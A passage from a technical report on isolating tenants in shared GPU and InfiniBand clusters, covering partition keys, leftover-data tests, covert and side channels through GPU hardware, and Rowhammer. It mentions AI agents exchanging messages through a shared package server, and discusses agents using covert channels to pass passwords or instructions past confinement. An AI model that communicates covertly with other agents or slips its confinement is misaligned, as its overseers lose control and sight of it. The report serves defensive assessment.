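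Fifteen bits of the P_Key identify the partition, and the sixteenth marks a port as a full or limited member. According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Network*, two limited members can't communicate, but any other combination can. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* explains that the default partition includes every available port in the fabric, so NVIDIA's security guidelines tell operators to give each tenant its own partition and to make all servers limited members of the default one. The management software stays a full member, so tenants' machines can reach it through the default partition but can't reach one another that way.

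The management key, or M_Key, is one of two further keys that protect this arrangement. It controls changes to a device's settings, including the list of partitions stored on each port. If the operator hasn't set one, a hostile server may be able to alter the partitions that are supposed to confine it. The subnet manager can give every port a different M_Key. NVIDIA's *Appendix* on security features says the subnet manager calculates each one from the port's identifier and a master value.

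The subnet-administration key, or SA_Key, protects a directory of what is on the fabric. In NVIDIA's implementation, the directory trusts requests with the correct key. It treats requests with a key of zero as untrusted but may still answer them, and it drops and reports requests with any other key. An optional setting restricts what untrusted requests can retrieve. NVIDIA leaves this setting off by default, but the runbook turns it on for sites with several tenants. With the setting off, an operator can have working partitions and still expose a list of its customers' machines.

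NVIDIA describes tenants on one InfiniBand fabric as "cryptographically and logically separated". "Cryptographically" is misleading for partitions, because a P_Key is a label that hardware compares and doesn't encrypt anything. It can't hide traffic from someone who controls a switch or the management software. The runbook tells operators to replace the software's six-digit default password, but it allows a new one of only four characters and shows an example access token that lasts ten years. An assessor should ask who holds such credentials, because anyone who has them can rearrange every partition in the cluster.

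### The view from inside a tenant

Suppose the assessor has administrator rights on tenant A's servers. On a correctly configured cluster, she should get roughly these results:

| Request from tenant A | Correct result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Contact A's own servers over the fabric | All of them answer | A's partition is wrong, or her tools don't work |
| Read the partition list of A's own port | Full member of A's partition, limited member of the default one | Full membership of the default partition |
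| Ask the InfiniBand directory for machines | A's own, and perhaps the manager | A guessable SA_Key or a shared partition |
| Map the fabric without any keys | Nothing beyond A's own adapter | No M_Key, or one that only prevents changes |
| Contact the management addresses of switches, DPUs and servers | No answer | An open management network |
| Contact storage servers on the underlay | No answer | Storage outside the tenant's overlay |

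The first row is needed because the expected result in most of the others is no reply. With the stricter directory setting on, the fabric drops forbidden requests without replying, but a broken cable or a missing driver also produces no reply. The assessor can interpret a lack of reply from other tenants' machines only after her own have answered.

Her tools may also behave differently from the operator's. Once the operator turns on management keys, engineers must supply key files to the main IBUtils2 diagnostic program, according to NVIDIA's *IBUtils2 Utility Documentation v2.24.0*. An engineer with those files will see the whole fabric, so a screenshot from the operator's console isn't evidence of what tenants can see.

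### Two InfiniBand failures

Nanos and colleagues, whose campaign the previous section describes, found two clusters that failed these checks. They used only a standard InfiniBand diagnostics package, which one provider had already installed.

The first finding seems to date from November 2025, before the main campaign. The provider had created a new partition but left the default one active, and had misconfigured the SA_Key. When the testers queried the directory, it returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, and some of the names revealed other customers and internal partitions. The testers stopped there, so the result proves that the provider exposed names, but not that the testers could have exchanged data with those machines.

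They told the provider to delete the default partition and change the SA_Key. NVIDIA instead advises keeping the default partition and limiting its members' rights, so a checklist that fails every fabric with an active default partition would reject some that follow this advice. Membership type determines which endpoints can communicate. If 532 endpoints are all full members of one partition, any of the 141,246 pairs can communicate. If only the manager is a full member and the other 531 are limited members, only the 531 pairs that include the manager can.

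The second case is the rushed handover mentioned earlier, where the provider had set no M_Key. The testers' servers were correctly full members of an isolated partition, but they were also full members of the default partition. Three discovery tools showed the testers 80 machines on the fabric, yet InfiniBand pings between their own four servers got no reply. A tester who had only tried to ping a neighbour would have got no reply and might have concluded that isolation was working.

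Nanos and colleagues blame the partition settings for both symptoms. The missing M_Key may better explain why the 80 machines were visible, because discovery tools use a class of management packet that the InfiniBand standard exempts from partition checks. In that case, correcting the partitions alone would have left the machines visible. The provider had to repair the fabric before the performance tests could run. If the cluster had otherwise worked, the isolation fault might have taken longer to find.

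### Management and storage networks

Operators can control an InfiniBand switch through the subnet manager, which sends instructions over the fabric, or by logging in over a separate management network. M_Keys protect only the fabric route. The management network needs its own isolation from tenants, and it usually also connects to the management controllers of the servers and DPUs. Nanos and colleagues count any tenant access to this network as a design fault, even if every device on it requires a password, because one weak password or unpatched controller would be enough for a tenant to compromise a device.

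Storage needs two checks for a similar reason. If tenant A can reach the storage server but is refused when it tries to open B's volume, only the server's permissions separate the two tenants, and with some file-sharing systems those permissions are weak protection. NFS, a widely used protocol, in its basic form accepts whatever user number the client machine supplies, and a tenant with administrator rights can supply any number. The assessor should test the permissions from an administrator's account, and separately test whether A can reach, over its network, any storage it doesn't use.

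On the second InfiniBand cluster, the provider also kept one key that gave administrator access to every server, and none of the servers was running its own firewall. Neither weakness gave one tenant a path to another, but anyone who stole the key could have logged in to every server without attacking the fabric.

### Who controls the DPU

A DPU can enforce separation only if the tenant on the server can't control it. Providers buy these cards largely to run firewall rules and tenant networks outside the tenant's operating system.

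According to Nanos and colleagues' summary of NVIDIA's documentation, BlueField DPUs have two trust models. In host-trusted mode, the default, the server's administrator can reach the DPU through an internal link called RShim and can install a new operating system on it. In zero-trust mode, the DPU disables that link, restricts firmware changes from the server, and appears to the server as an ordinary network card. The default suits a company whose own staff run both the server and the DPU. But a provider that rents out whole servers usually gives the customer administrator rights, so the default lets the customer rewrite the firewall meant to contain them.

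The testers looked for the link at a handful of providers and found it on at least one server. They report no attempt to change anything through it. They also mention a 2025 flaw in the cards' management software that a tenant might be able to exploit through the link, but this is their inference, since the public advisory doesn't mention RShim.

Reinstalling the server doesn't undo changes to the DPU, because the installer rewrites the server's disk, while the DPU's firmware and operating system are stored on the card. A tenant could alter the card and return the server, and the alteration would still be there for the next customer. Switching to zero-trust mode afterwards would block new changes from the server but wouldn't remove earlier ones.

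This makes the DPU awkward to check from inside a tenant. If the assessor finds no link to the card, she can't easily tamper with it, but she also can't check whether someone else has. She needs either records showing that the operator rewrites the card's firmware and operating system between tenants, or a signed firmware report from the card itself, which a later section covers.

### Computing paths and sending probes

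A probe is a test packet that checks one case on one path. Firewalls usually examine two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol number in a packet's header. These fields total 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Trying them all from a single port at a million probes per second would take more than 10¹⁷ years.

Automated reachability analysis avoids this by working on sets of packets. Peyman Kazemian, George Varghese and Nick McKeown described an influential version in *Header Space Analysis* (2012). The program takes the cabling plan and the rules of every switch, router and firewall. It starts with every packet that tenant A could send, then works out which of them the first device would drop, change or forward, and to where. It repeats this at each following device. If *H* is the set of all possible headers and *T*ᵢ describes what device *i* does to a set of packets,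 the packets that can get from A to B are

$$R(A,B) \;=\; \bigcup_{\text{paths } 1,\dots,k} T_k(\cdots T_2(T_1(H))\cdots),$$

where the union covers every path from A's ports to B's. The fabric isolates B from A if this set is empty. When it isn't, the program can list the packets that get through and the rules that let them pass. The calculation is feasible because a rule such as "drop everything from this range of addresses" handles an enormous set of packets in one step.

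InfiniBand partitions need only a simple version of this, since the membership lists determine which ports can communicate. NVIDIA's management software includes a related check called Continuous Security Verification, which analyses the settings and logs and reports a "Security Health Score" with suggested repairs. NVIDIA publishes no figures on how many faults the check detects. Testing the partition settings is optional, so a provider who quotes a score should say whether those settings were tested.

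Reachability analysis covers every packet, but only in the network that its input describes. The real network can differ if faulty software keeps a switch from following its rules or an engineer has plugged a cable into the wrong port. An analysis that stops at the switch ports also misses paths that depend on a choice made inside the server, like the wrong network card in the earlier Juniper example. If the operator's list still assigns tenant A a server it has returned, the analysis will treat the wrong paths as allowed.

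Network analysis can also miss communication through a service that both tenants may use. The agents at OpenAI that exchanged messages through a package server each had permission to reach that server. An analysis would have correctly shown two permitted paths and no direct path between the agents, but it would have missed the messages passing through the server.

Probes, by contrast, go through the real cables, switches and software, so they can reveal faults that nobody put in the model. But they cover few combinations and start from few places, and their results soon go out of date. It is sensible to combine the methods by computing all the paths, then probing a random sample of destinations, including some classed as reachable in the analysis and some classed as unreachable. If the results disagree, the model is wrong somewhere, and the operator should find out why before relying on its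 other results.

### Searching for a previous tenant's data

Data left on a machine after its tenant has gone needs a separate test, because network checks don't detect it. In the basic test, the tester writes a long random marker to a disk or to memory, releases the resource, obtains it again from a second account, and searches for the marker. She should search before writing anything, and read the raw device, because a file system normally doesn't show what is in unused space. She should also use a new marker each time, so that a match shows which handover failed.

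The third step is the hard one because a cloud may give her a different server or a different part of the same disk, in which case a clean search proves nothing. Serial numbers can confirm that she has the same GPU or drive, but often not the same blocks of storage. The provider can solve this by reserving hardware for the test, but it then knows which handovers she will examine.

A shared GPU can also be handed from one program to another many times a second. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected GPUs did not clear local memory, a small, fast store that groups of threads use while they calculate, before running another user's program. The researchers applied the marker test on a very short timescale, having one program fill local memory with a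 known value and another look for it. They then used the leak to reconstruct a language model's answers from a separate process. On one AMD card, about 181 megabytes leaked for each question to a model with seven billion parameters. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected.

A provider that thoroughly wiped its GPUs between customers would still have had this flaw if several customers shared a GPU at the same time. Anyone making an assurance claim about residual data therefore has to state which handovers it covers.

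### The Cloudflare disk flaw

The best-documented recent case involved disks at Cloudflare Containers, which runs customers' programs on servers that many accounts share. In September 2026, Oren Yomtov of the security firm Accomplish reported that a customer could read data from other customers' deleted containers, and Cloudflare (2026) published its own account later that month. Cloudflare Containers isn't a GPU rental service, but any cluster that divides disks the same way could have the same fault.

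The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Fixes Flaw That Let One Container Read Another Customer's Leftover Disk* (2026) attributes the flaw to a shared storage pool that Cloudflare had set not to wipe blocks before reuse. The pool allocated disk space in 64-kilobyte blocks, so if a new container wrote 4 kilobytes to a reused block, the other 60 kept their previous contents. The researchers found leftover data in 18 of 24 attempts. They also reported it on 20 of 22 machines across four continents, a count that must include other tests because 18 successes can't cover 20 machines. The recovered blocks held complete databases and, according to the researchers, credential files.

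These researchers looked for any data they hadn't written, rather than for a marker of their own. This is far more likely to succeed when a tester can't choose the server, but it means handling other people's files. To limit the harm, their scripts reported only counts and file formats. An attacker couldn't choose whose data would turn up, and the researchers didn't show that they could change live data.

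Linux developers anticipated this danger in 2012. dm-devel's design note *thinp zeroing* explains that the system wipes each new block so that one user's data can't appear on another's disk. Administrators can turn wiping off where leaks don't matter, such as on a desktop computer. Larsson's *devmapper*, an old change to the container program Docker, turned it off for speed. Larsson called this safe because containers reached the disk through a file system that hid unwritten space. That argument fails when a tenant can read the raw disk, as Cloudflare's customers could. It isn't publicly known whether Cloudflare had relied on the same argument. Ebner (2026) proposed in February that Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines, should refuse to use a pool that has wiping turned off. Such a check takes moments and would catch this fault on every server that runs it.

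The repair also shows that a retest can pass while leftover data remains. Cloudflare first turned wiping back on, and on 14 September the researchers confirmed that their method no longer worked. But old data remained on the disks of running containers and in caches from which new containers could inherit it. Cloudflare cleared that data by 19 September. Something similar happened with storage for OpenStack, an open-source cloud system. *ScaleIO (thin) volumes contain previous data (follow-up to 1699573)* records that developers fixed a leak for one type of volume and later found it in another.

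Cloudflare searched its disk-activity records and found no sign that anyone else had used the method. It didn't say how far back the records went or when it had turned wiping off, so outsiders can't tell how much of the exposure period the search covered.

### How many handovers to test

Suppose each handover has a probability *q* of leaving data that the test would find. If handovers are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs

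$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1 ,$$

so she needs 299 clean handovers. Excluding a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. If her search would notice only half of the failures, she needs 598 to exclude a true rate of 1%. A fault as common as Cloudflare's is much easier to find: at 18 successes in 24, just two tries would reveal it 94% of the time.

The assumption of independence is often wrong. Suppose 1% of servers never wipe their disks and the rest always do. A tester who performs 30 handovers on each of ten servers has 300 results, more than the formula requires. But she has sampled only ten servers, and the chance that they include a bad one is less than 10%. Her handovers may also be too similar. If wiping fails only when a job crashes or a server loses power, testing only orderly releases won't reveal the failure.

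The operator can check for leftover data better than any tenant can, because its machines change hands all the time. Fastly, which delivers web content, used its position as an operator to test a faster way of clearing memory between requests. Fastly's *How to Tame Varnish Memory Usage Safely* reports that its servers kept wiping everything during the test, so the untested method never put customers at risk. The servers also recorded how much the new method would have wiped and checked about one operation in 20,000 for data beyond that point, which came to more than a million checks per second across thousands of machines. A GPU provider could similarly search a random sample of returned machines before reassigning them. However, Fastly's checks sampled ordinary traffic, so they would rarely include deliberately constructed cases. A provider should therefore add crashes, interrupted wipes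 and partly filled blocks to its sample.

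## Measuring leaks through shared accelerator hardware

Even if every switch setting is correct and the operator wipes every machine between tenants, two tenants running at the same time can still affect each other through unpartitioned hardware components. No configuration file lists these components, so researchers find them by having one party vary its use of a component while another times its own work.

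### How to measure a leak

In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) divided an NVIDIA H100 into MIG instances, each with its own part of the second-level cache. In one instance they ran a program that only counts. It barely uses the cache, so a large number of cache requests would have to come from somewhere else. They then tried different activities in a second instance. Ordinary reads and writes had no effect, but whenever the second instance launched new GPU work, NVIDIA's profiler recorded a jump in the counting program's cache requests. The extra requests were memory barriers, which make the hardware finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones, and they were crossing from one partition to the other.

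The profiler usually requires administrator rights, so a tenant often can't use it. Gu and colleagues therefore looked for an effect that any tenant could time. They found that one type of load instruction ran consistently slower while the other instance issued barriers. A sender can issue barriers to signal a one and stay idle to signal a zero, and a receiver can read the message by timing its own loads.

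Researchers usually measure such a signal in two ways. In a covert-channel test, they control both ends, send random bits, and report the bits per second and the error rate. This shows roughly how fast the component can carry information when someone is trying to send it. In a side-channel test, the victim runs ordinary workloads that the researchers already know. They record timings, train a classifier on some of the recordings, and report how often it recognises the workloads in the rest. This shows what a spy could learn from a victim who isn't trying to send anything, which is usually far less than a deliberate sender could transmit.

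Both tests need a comparison with chance. A classifier that is right half the time is doing well if it is picking among 20 models, where guessing would succeed 5% of the time, but it is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Timings also drift as a machine warms up or its load changes, so researchers should take idle and active measurements in random order. If they record all the idle ones first, they may mistake drift for a leak.

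### Earlier channels through links and address caches

*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) described several channels between the GPUs of a single server, on machines too old to have MIG. Later work concentrated on NVLink. In *Beyond the Bridge*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024) sent 45,500 bits per second from one GPU to another through congestion on the link. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) reached about 70,600 bits per second, with 4.78% of bits wrong.

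*NVBleed* also reports a leak between two virtual machines on Google Cloud. Each VM had its own GPUs, and the attacker couldn't congest the victim's link, so it had no delays to measure. But NVIDIA's performance counters for the link included other users' traffic. From these counters alone, Zhang and colleagues could usually identify which 3D character the victim was rendering. NVIDIA had released a driver that can restrict access to the counters, but cloud customers can generally choose their own driver version, so an attacker could install an older one. The restriction therefore protects tenants only if the provider also controls which drivers they install. All these measurements used P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, so they are weak evidence about the links in current servers.

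Researchers have also studied leaks through the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a cache that stores recent translations from a program's addresses to physical memory. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) cites research showing that the last level of this cache is not properly partitioned between MIG instances, which makes a covert channel possible. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) extended the idea to VMs that take turns on one GPU through NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, an arrangement that Microsoft and Alibaba both rent out. They identified, with up to 91% accuracy, which web pages a virtual desktop user was visiting.

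NVIDIA told Jin and colleagues in March 2025 that the leak was not a bug, but that its newer GPUs would isolate these caches better. So tenants on existing GPUs can't expect a fix.

### The migration counters in PAGE404

The GH200 is an NVIDIA module that joins an Arm processor to a GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, but reading its own memory is faster, so the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of the processor's memory. When a count reaches 256, the driver copies the 64-kilobyte page in use into the GPU's memory. The whole GPU shares a pool of 256 of these counters, which Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported in *PAGE404* in October 2026.

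The test for sharing relied on the small number of counters. When the GPU reads too many regions, a new region takes over an older one's counter, and the old count is lost. In the test, a program in one partition read a page 254 times and paused. A program in another partition then read several hundred pages of its own, after which the first program read its page twice more. If the first program's counter had survived, the page would move to the GPU. Otherwise, it would stay where it was. The page usually stayed once the second program had read about 360 to 380 pages. This number was the same with MIG on or off, so partitioning did not protect the counters.

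The covert channel uses the same effect. The sender takes over the receiver's counter to signal a one and stays idle to signal a zero. The receiver checks whether its page has moved. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent 10,000 random bits and measured 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. Using two groups of counters at once raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second, with about 5% errors. The researchers modified the driver to work out how the counters were arranged, but the channel itself needs no special privileges.

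A second channel runs through the driver, which all the containers on the machine share. One tenant's activity delays the driver, so another tenant's memory page takes longer to move. This channel carried about 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but only about half of the runs delivered the message. The two channels had similar rates, so comparing them also requires measuring how often each one works.

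The side-channel tests mostly used these delays:

| What the spy tried to identify | Number of candidates | Best accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GPU sample program | 25 | About 94% | 4% |
| A language model | 20 | About 94% | 5% |
| A language model, after training on another provider's machine | 20 | 72% | 5% |
| A benchmark that runs only on the processor | 25 | 89% | 4% |
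| A GPU calculation, from the counters themselves | 10 | About 94% | 10% |

These are strong results for signals that crossed a MIG boundary, but the conditions favoured the spy. The victim was always running something from a list the classifier had already learned. The language models were small, with at most about three billion parameters. For the counter test, the researchers changed the victim programs to use the kind of memory the counters track. The 72% result is the most realistic of the language-model tests, because a spy would probably have to train the classifier on a different machine. But it relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, which a spy who arrived later would miss.

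The estimate of prompt length in Nazaraliyev and colleagues' work covers the prompt and the answer combined, and most of that length is the answer. They ran 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and estimated the number of tokens (words or parts of words) with an average error of 4.6. The prompts were only 8 to 18 tokens long, while the answers ranged from 9 to 128. The method also depends on the spy seeing the victim's GPU process start and shut down. A normal model server keeps running between requests and handles several at once, so the accuracy there could be much lower.

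The explanation of the processor-only result also has a gap. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the delays to a lock that the driver needs to read a process's memory map, but each process has its own lock, and the spy and the victim are separate processes. The signal may be real but have another cause, such as competition for processor time. An operator would need to know the cause, because fixing the wrong one could leave the leak open.

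### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA did not treat these findings as a security issue, saying that the leak is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't require the tenants to share an NVLink connection. The tenants share the counters and the driver, and when several GH200s work together, the driver can produce the same delays even without a shared link.

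The researchers have the better argument on the second reason, since their measurements show a signal between partitions however the links are arranged. NVIDIA may have meant that tenants who distrust each other shouldn't share a GH200 at all. That position would be defensible, but it would also mean that MIG on this module is unsuitable for separating rival customers, which a customer would want to know before renting a partition.

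"Coarse-grained" is a fair description of the side channel. The spy watched for 48 seconds to identify one model out of 20, which reveals at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. That is less than a tenth of a bit per second, but the covert channel carries 8,500 bits per second through the same hardware. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also outline a more precise attack that would estimate, to within 5%, how often a victim had read a region of memory. They present it as future work, so it deserves less weight than the measured results.

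As a fix, they suggest giving each partition its own counters and its own driver. The separate counters would need new hardware. Separate drivers aren't available on Arm systems such as this one, and they might not be enough. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite a newer attack, MIGraine, that detects page faults across MIG instances even when each instance has its own virtual GPU.

### Separate GPUs on one memory controller

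A tenant with a whole GPU doesn't share its caches and counters with other tenants, but the GPUs in a server still share host memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured a leak through this memory in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. Their attacker uses one GPU to repeatedly read its own buffer in host memory and times the reads. When a victim on another GPU writes to host memory, the attacker's reads can slow down because both GPUs' requests go through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes to the memory chips.

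The slowdown depends mainly on how many different pages of memory the victim writes to. At 4 gigabytes per second, writes spread over a large region delayed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes that kept reusing a small region caused no such delay. Song and colleagues think the IOMMU causes the delay because it has to look up each page's address in tables that are themselves in host memory. Writing to more pages causes more lookups, which compete with the attacker's reads.

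Their controls are the most useful part of the work for judging a claim like this. Neither heavy arithmetic nor a flood of driver calls on the victim GPU produced the signal, so general activity couldn't explain it. The delay was 70 to 79 nanoseconds with the IOMMU on, disappeared when they turned it off, and returned to 70 nanoseconds when they turned it back on. A delay that had merely drifted away would probably not have come back. The attacker's normal read time also fell by 116 nanoseconds while the IOMMU was off, which confirmed that the setting had taken effect.

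The researchers ran another control to locate the leak, using a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller. A victim on the attacker's controller added 336 nanoseconds to the read time, while a victim on the other controller added 0.3 nanoseconds. To rule out the possibility that the second victim wasn't writing anything, they moved the attacker to that victim's controller, and the delay rose to 381 nanoseconds.

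These tests leave little doubt that the leak is at the memory controller. The role of the address lookups is less certain, because turning off the IOMMU can change other things about how a GPU reaches memory. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, and they couldn't repeat the IOMMU test on the two machines they didn't administer.

The covert channel carried 20 bits per second. The first message of 512 random bits arrived without error, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. In later messages, 1% to 2% of bits were wrong. At 100 bits per second, the error rate rose to about 9%.

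### Answer lengths and refusals

An attacker can use the same delays to estimate the length of an answer from a neighbour's language model, because a longer answer takes longer to generate and so the delays last longer. Song and colleagues tested this on models that kept part of their weights in host memory, a common way to run a model that doesn't fit on the GPU. When the attacker could tell where each request began and ended, the estimated lengths had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the actual lengths (1 would be a perfect ordering).

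That figure comes from answers whose length the researchers fixed in advance. When answers could end naturally, within a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The attack also failed completely on three of nine fresh runs with the larger models, because the attacker split one answer into several or merged several into one. The attack needs requests to arrive one at a time, about two seconds apart, so in its present form it would fail on a busy server with many users. It also needs the host memory to be under load, though the attacker can create that load.

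Some models refuse a forbidden request in a sentence or two but answer a permitted one at length, so an attacker can guess from the duration whether the model refused. Song and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, for which random guessing gives 50%. It reached 95.5% on a very small Qwen model. On a larger Qwen model it was 65% and 82% in two runs, and a third run failed. The attack was no better than chance on Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 requests, which left hardly anything to detect. The 95.5% given in the abstract is accurate but is the best case.

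### A production server below the leakage floor

Song and colleagues also tried to cause leaks in a more typical system. They ran vLLM, a widely used model server, with LMCache, which moves parts of the KV cache to host memory. They tested four workloads, including one that kept 48 requests running at once and one that forced the server to keep replacing its stored data.

None of the four workloads leaked. The score is the probability that a reading taken while the server is busy is higher than one taken while it is idle, so 0.5 means the readings contain no usable difference. All four scored between 0.495 and 0.497. Traffic peaked at 8.47 gigabytes per second, a level at which the researchers' artificial workload had leaked strongly, but vLLM wrote in short bursts, so the average was much lower. In a separate sweep with artificial traffic, the researchers detected no leakage when the average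 was below about 2 gigabytes per second, which they call the leakage floor.

This is good news for operators with a similar setup, and the researchers deserve credit for looking for a negative result and publishing it. The floor is only a rough guide, though, because it comes from a single set of runs in which the attacker's read times drifted by more than the leak itself. It also describes only what this attacker could detect, and an attacker who removed noise better might find a signal below it.

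Operators can nearly eliminate the leak by putting tenants who distrust each other on separate memory controllers. In the tests, the two controllers belonged to different processors, so a server with two processors and eight GPUs might have room for only two such tenants unless each processor's memory can be divided further. A victim can also hide its pattern by constantly writing to a fixed 256 megabytes of memory. With this defence, even a retrained attacker did no better than chance. Song and colleagues haven't measured how much either defence reduces performance. They planned to notify manufacturers and cloud providers but had not reported doing so, so there is no vendor reply to compare with NVIDIA's on PAGE404.

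### From bit rate to capacity

A rate and an error rate are hard to compare between channels, because a fast channel with many errors may deliver less than a slow, clean one. Information theory combines them into a capacity, the highest rate at which a sender could deliver a message reliably with ideal error correction. The simplest model is the binary symmetric channel, in which each bit has the same independent chance *e* of arriving flipped. If the sender transmits *R* bits per second, the capacity is

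$$C = R\,\bigl(1 - H(e)\bigr), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

*H*(*e*) is the fraction of the channel that error correction uses up. It is zero when there are no errors and one when half the bits are wrong, since the receiver might then as well toss a coin. For the main PAGE404 channel, *e* is 0.015 and *H*(*e*) is about 0.112, so

$$C = 8{,}500 \times (1 - 0.112) \approx 7{,}500 \text{ bits per second}.$$

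An encryption key of 256 bits would pass in about 0.03 seconds. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each contains 560 billion bits, which would take more than two years. The other channels compare as follows:

| Channel | Bits sent per second | Errors | Capacity (bits per second) | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 70 billion 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory, separate GPUs | 20 | 2% | 17 | 15 seconds | About 1,000 years |
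| GH200 counters, one group | 8,500 | 1.5% | 7,500 | 0.03 seconds | 2.4 years |
| GH200 counters, two groups | 15,500 | 5% | 11,100 | 0.02 seconds | 1.6 years |
| NVLink, older GPUs | 70,600 | 4.78% | 51,000 | 0.005 seconds | About 4 months |

Sending faster doesn't always increase a channel's capacity much. Song and colleagues' channel had an error rate of 0.5% in its one test at 50 bits per second and about 9% at 100, so doubling the speed raises the capacity only from about 48 to 56 bits per second.

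The capacities are approximate because Nazaraliyev and colleagues counted lost and extra bits as errors along with flipped bits. A lost bit is harder to correct than a flipped one, since it shifts all the bits after it. The times assume that the sender and receiver stay on the same hardware without interruption, and that the sender can already read the key or the weights. Without such a sender, an attacker has only the side channel, and none of the side-channel attacks described here extracted a key or a weight.

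### The 1985 bandwidth guidelines

The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1985, known as the Orange Book, graded computers for handling classified information. Developers who wanted one of the higher grades had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. The criteria classed bandwidths above 100 bits per second as high and those below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. They also recommended that systems be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel that could exceed one bit in ten seconds.

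By these guidelines, the PAGE404 channel has about 75 times the bandwidth that counts as high. The host-memory channel falls between the two main thresholds.

The 1985 criteria used 100 bits per second because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device could print. Terminals have since changed, but keys are still small enough to leak through a slow channel. At the acceptable rate of 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes. If a tenant replaces its keys every hour, the channel's capacity would have to stay below 256/3,600, or about 0.07 bits per second, to prevent a whole key from leaking before it expires. That is lower than the rate at which the criteria advised keeping records.

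### When a slow or coarse leak matters

The case for tolerating some leakage is reasonable, because an operator who removed the last traces would lose much of the benefit of sharing. Copying a large model through the GH200's counters would take two years, by which time the model may be out of date, and this should reassure a company whose main fear is such copying. On older NVLink hardware it would take only four months, which is less reassuring, and a thief might be satisfied with a compressed copy or part of the model.

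The argument is much weaker for small secrets, and some secrets in AI systems are only one bit. For example, an AI agent's instructions often include whether it must ask a person before it does something with serious consequences, such as deleting files. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a spy sharing the agent's GPU could discover this setting. The spy and the agent took turns using either a whole A100 or a single MIG instance on it. The spy knew the two possible settings and the agent's task, and it timed only its own work.

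In the main measurement, the spy identified the setting with 94% balanced accuracy. It was still right about 89% of the time on tasks where the agent would have made the same decision under either setting, so watching the agent's actions would not have revealed the setting. The setting leaks because the model sends each token to a few of its many internal components, called experts, and the instructions influence which experts it uses. Someone who wanted to trick agents into harmful actions could use this leak to find agents that won't ask first.

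The experiment shows that a very small amount of information can be worth stealing, but it has important limits. The spying increased the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an attentive operator would notice. Fu and colleagues also used software that runs each expert as a separate piece of work, which makes the pattern easier to see, and no third tenant was adding noise. Since the spy and the agent shared a GPU or a MIG instance, the experiment did not test the boundary between MIG instances.

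How much a leak matters also depends on who might use it. A company worried about a curious competitor should look at the side-channel results, which for PAGE404 support NVIDIA's view that the leak is coarse. An operator trying to confine an AI agent should look at the covert-channel rate, because the agent itself could be the sender. At 7,500 bits per second, two agents in separate MIG partitions could exchange more than 900 characters of plain text a second. Even 20 bits per second, or about two characters, would be enough to pass a password or a short instruction.

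Anyone deciding whether to accept a leak also has to allow for better attacks. A published rate is what one team achieved with the methods it had, so the hardware can leak data at least that fast. The best published rate over NVLink rose by more than half between 2024 and 2025, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues nearly doubled their own rate by using a second group of counters.

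## Memory corruption and crashes that spread between tenants

Tenants who share memory can corrupt each other's data as well as spy on each other, and corruption attacks have improved much faster than the timing attacks. On NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that clouds also rent out, the first published attack flipped 16 bits per gigabyte in 2025. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure had risen to more than 114,000 by August 2026.

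### How Rowhammer flips a neighbour's bits

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell. The cells are arranged in rows, and reading one cell activates its whole row. If a program activates one row many thousands of times within a few milliseconds, the rows beside it lose charge and some of their bits flip. This effect is called Rowhammer. The program never accesses the neighbouring rows, so restricting which addresses it may use doesn't prevent the flips. If those rows hold another tenant's data, the flips corrupt it.

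Memory chips have two defences. They refresh every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in the A6000's GDDR6 memory, to restore charge before too much leaks. They also track heavily used rows and give the neighbouring rows extra refreshes. But the tracker can follow only a few rows at a time, so attackers also access decoy rows until it misses the rows used in the attack.

### What error correction can and cannot repair

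Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. On each read, the hardware recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A flip at position *i* produces its own pattern of mismatches, *h*ᵢ, and several flips produce the combination (exclusive-or) of their patterns:

$$s_1 = h_i, \qquad s_2 = h_i \oplus h_j, \qquad s_3 = h_i \oplus h_j \oplus h_k .$$

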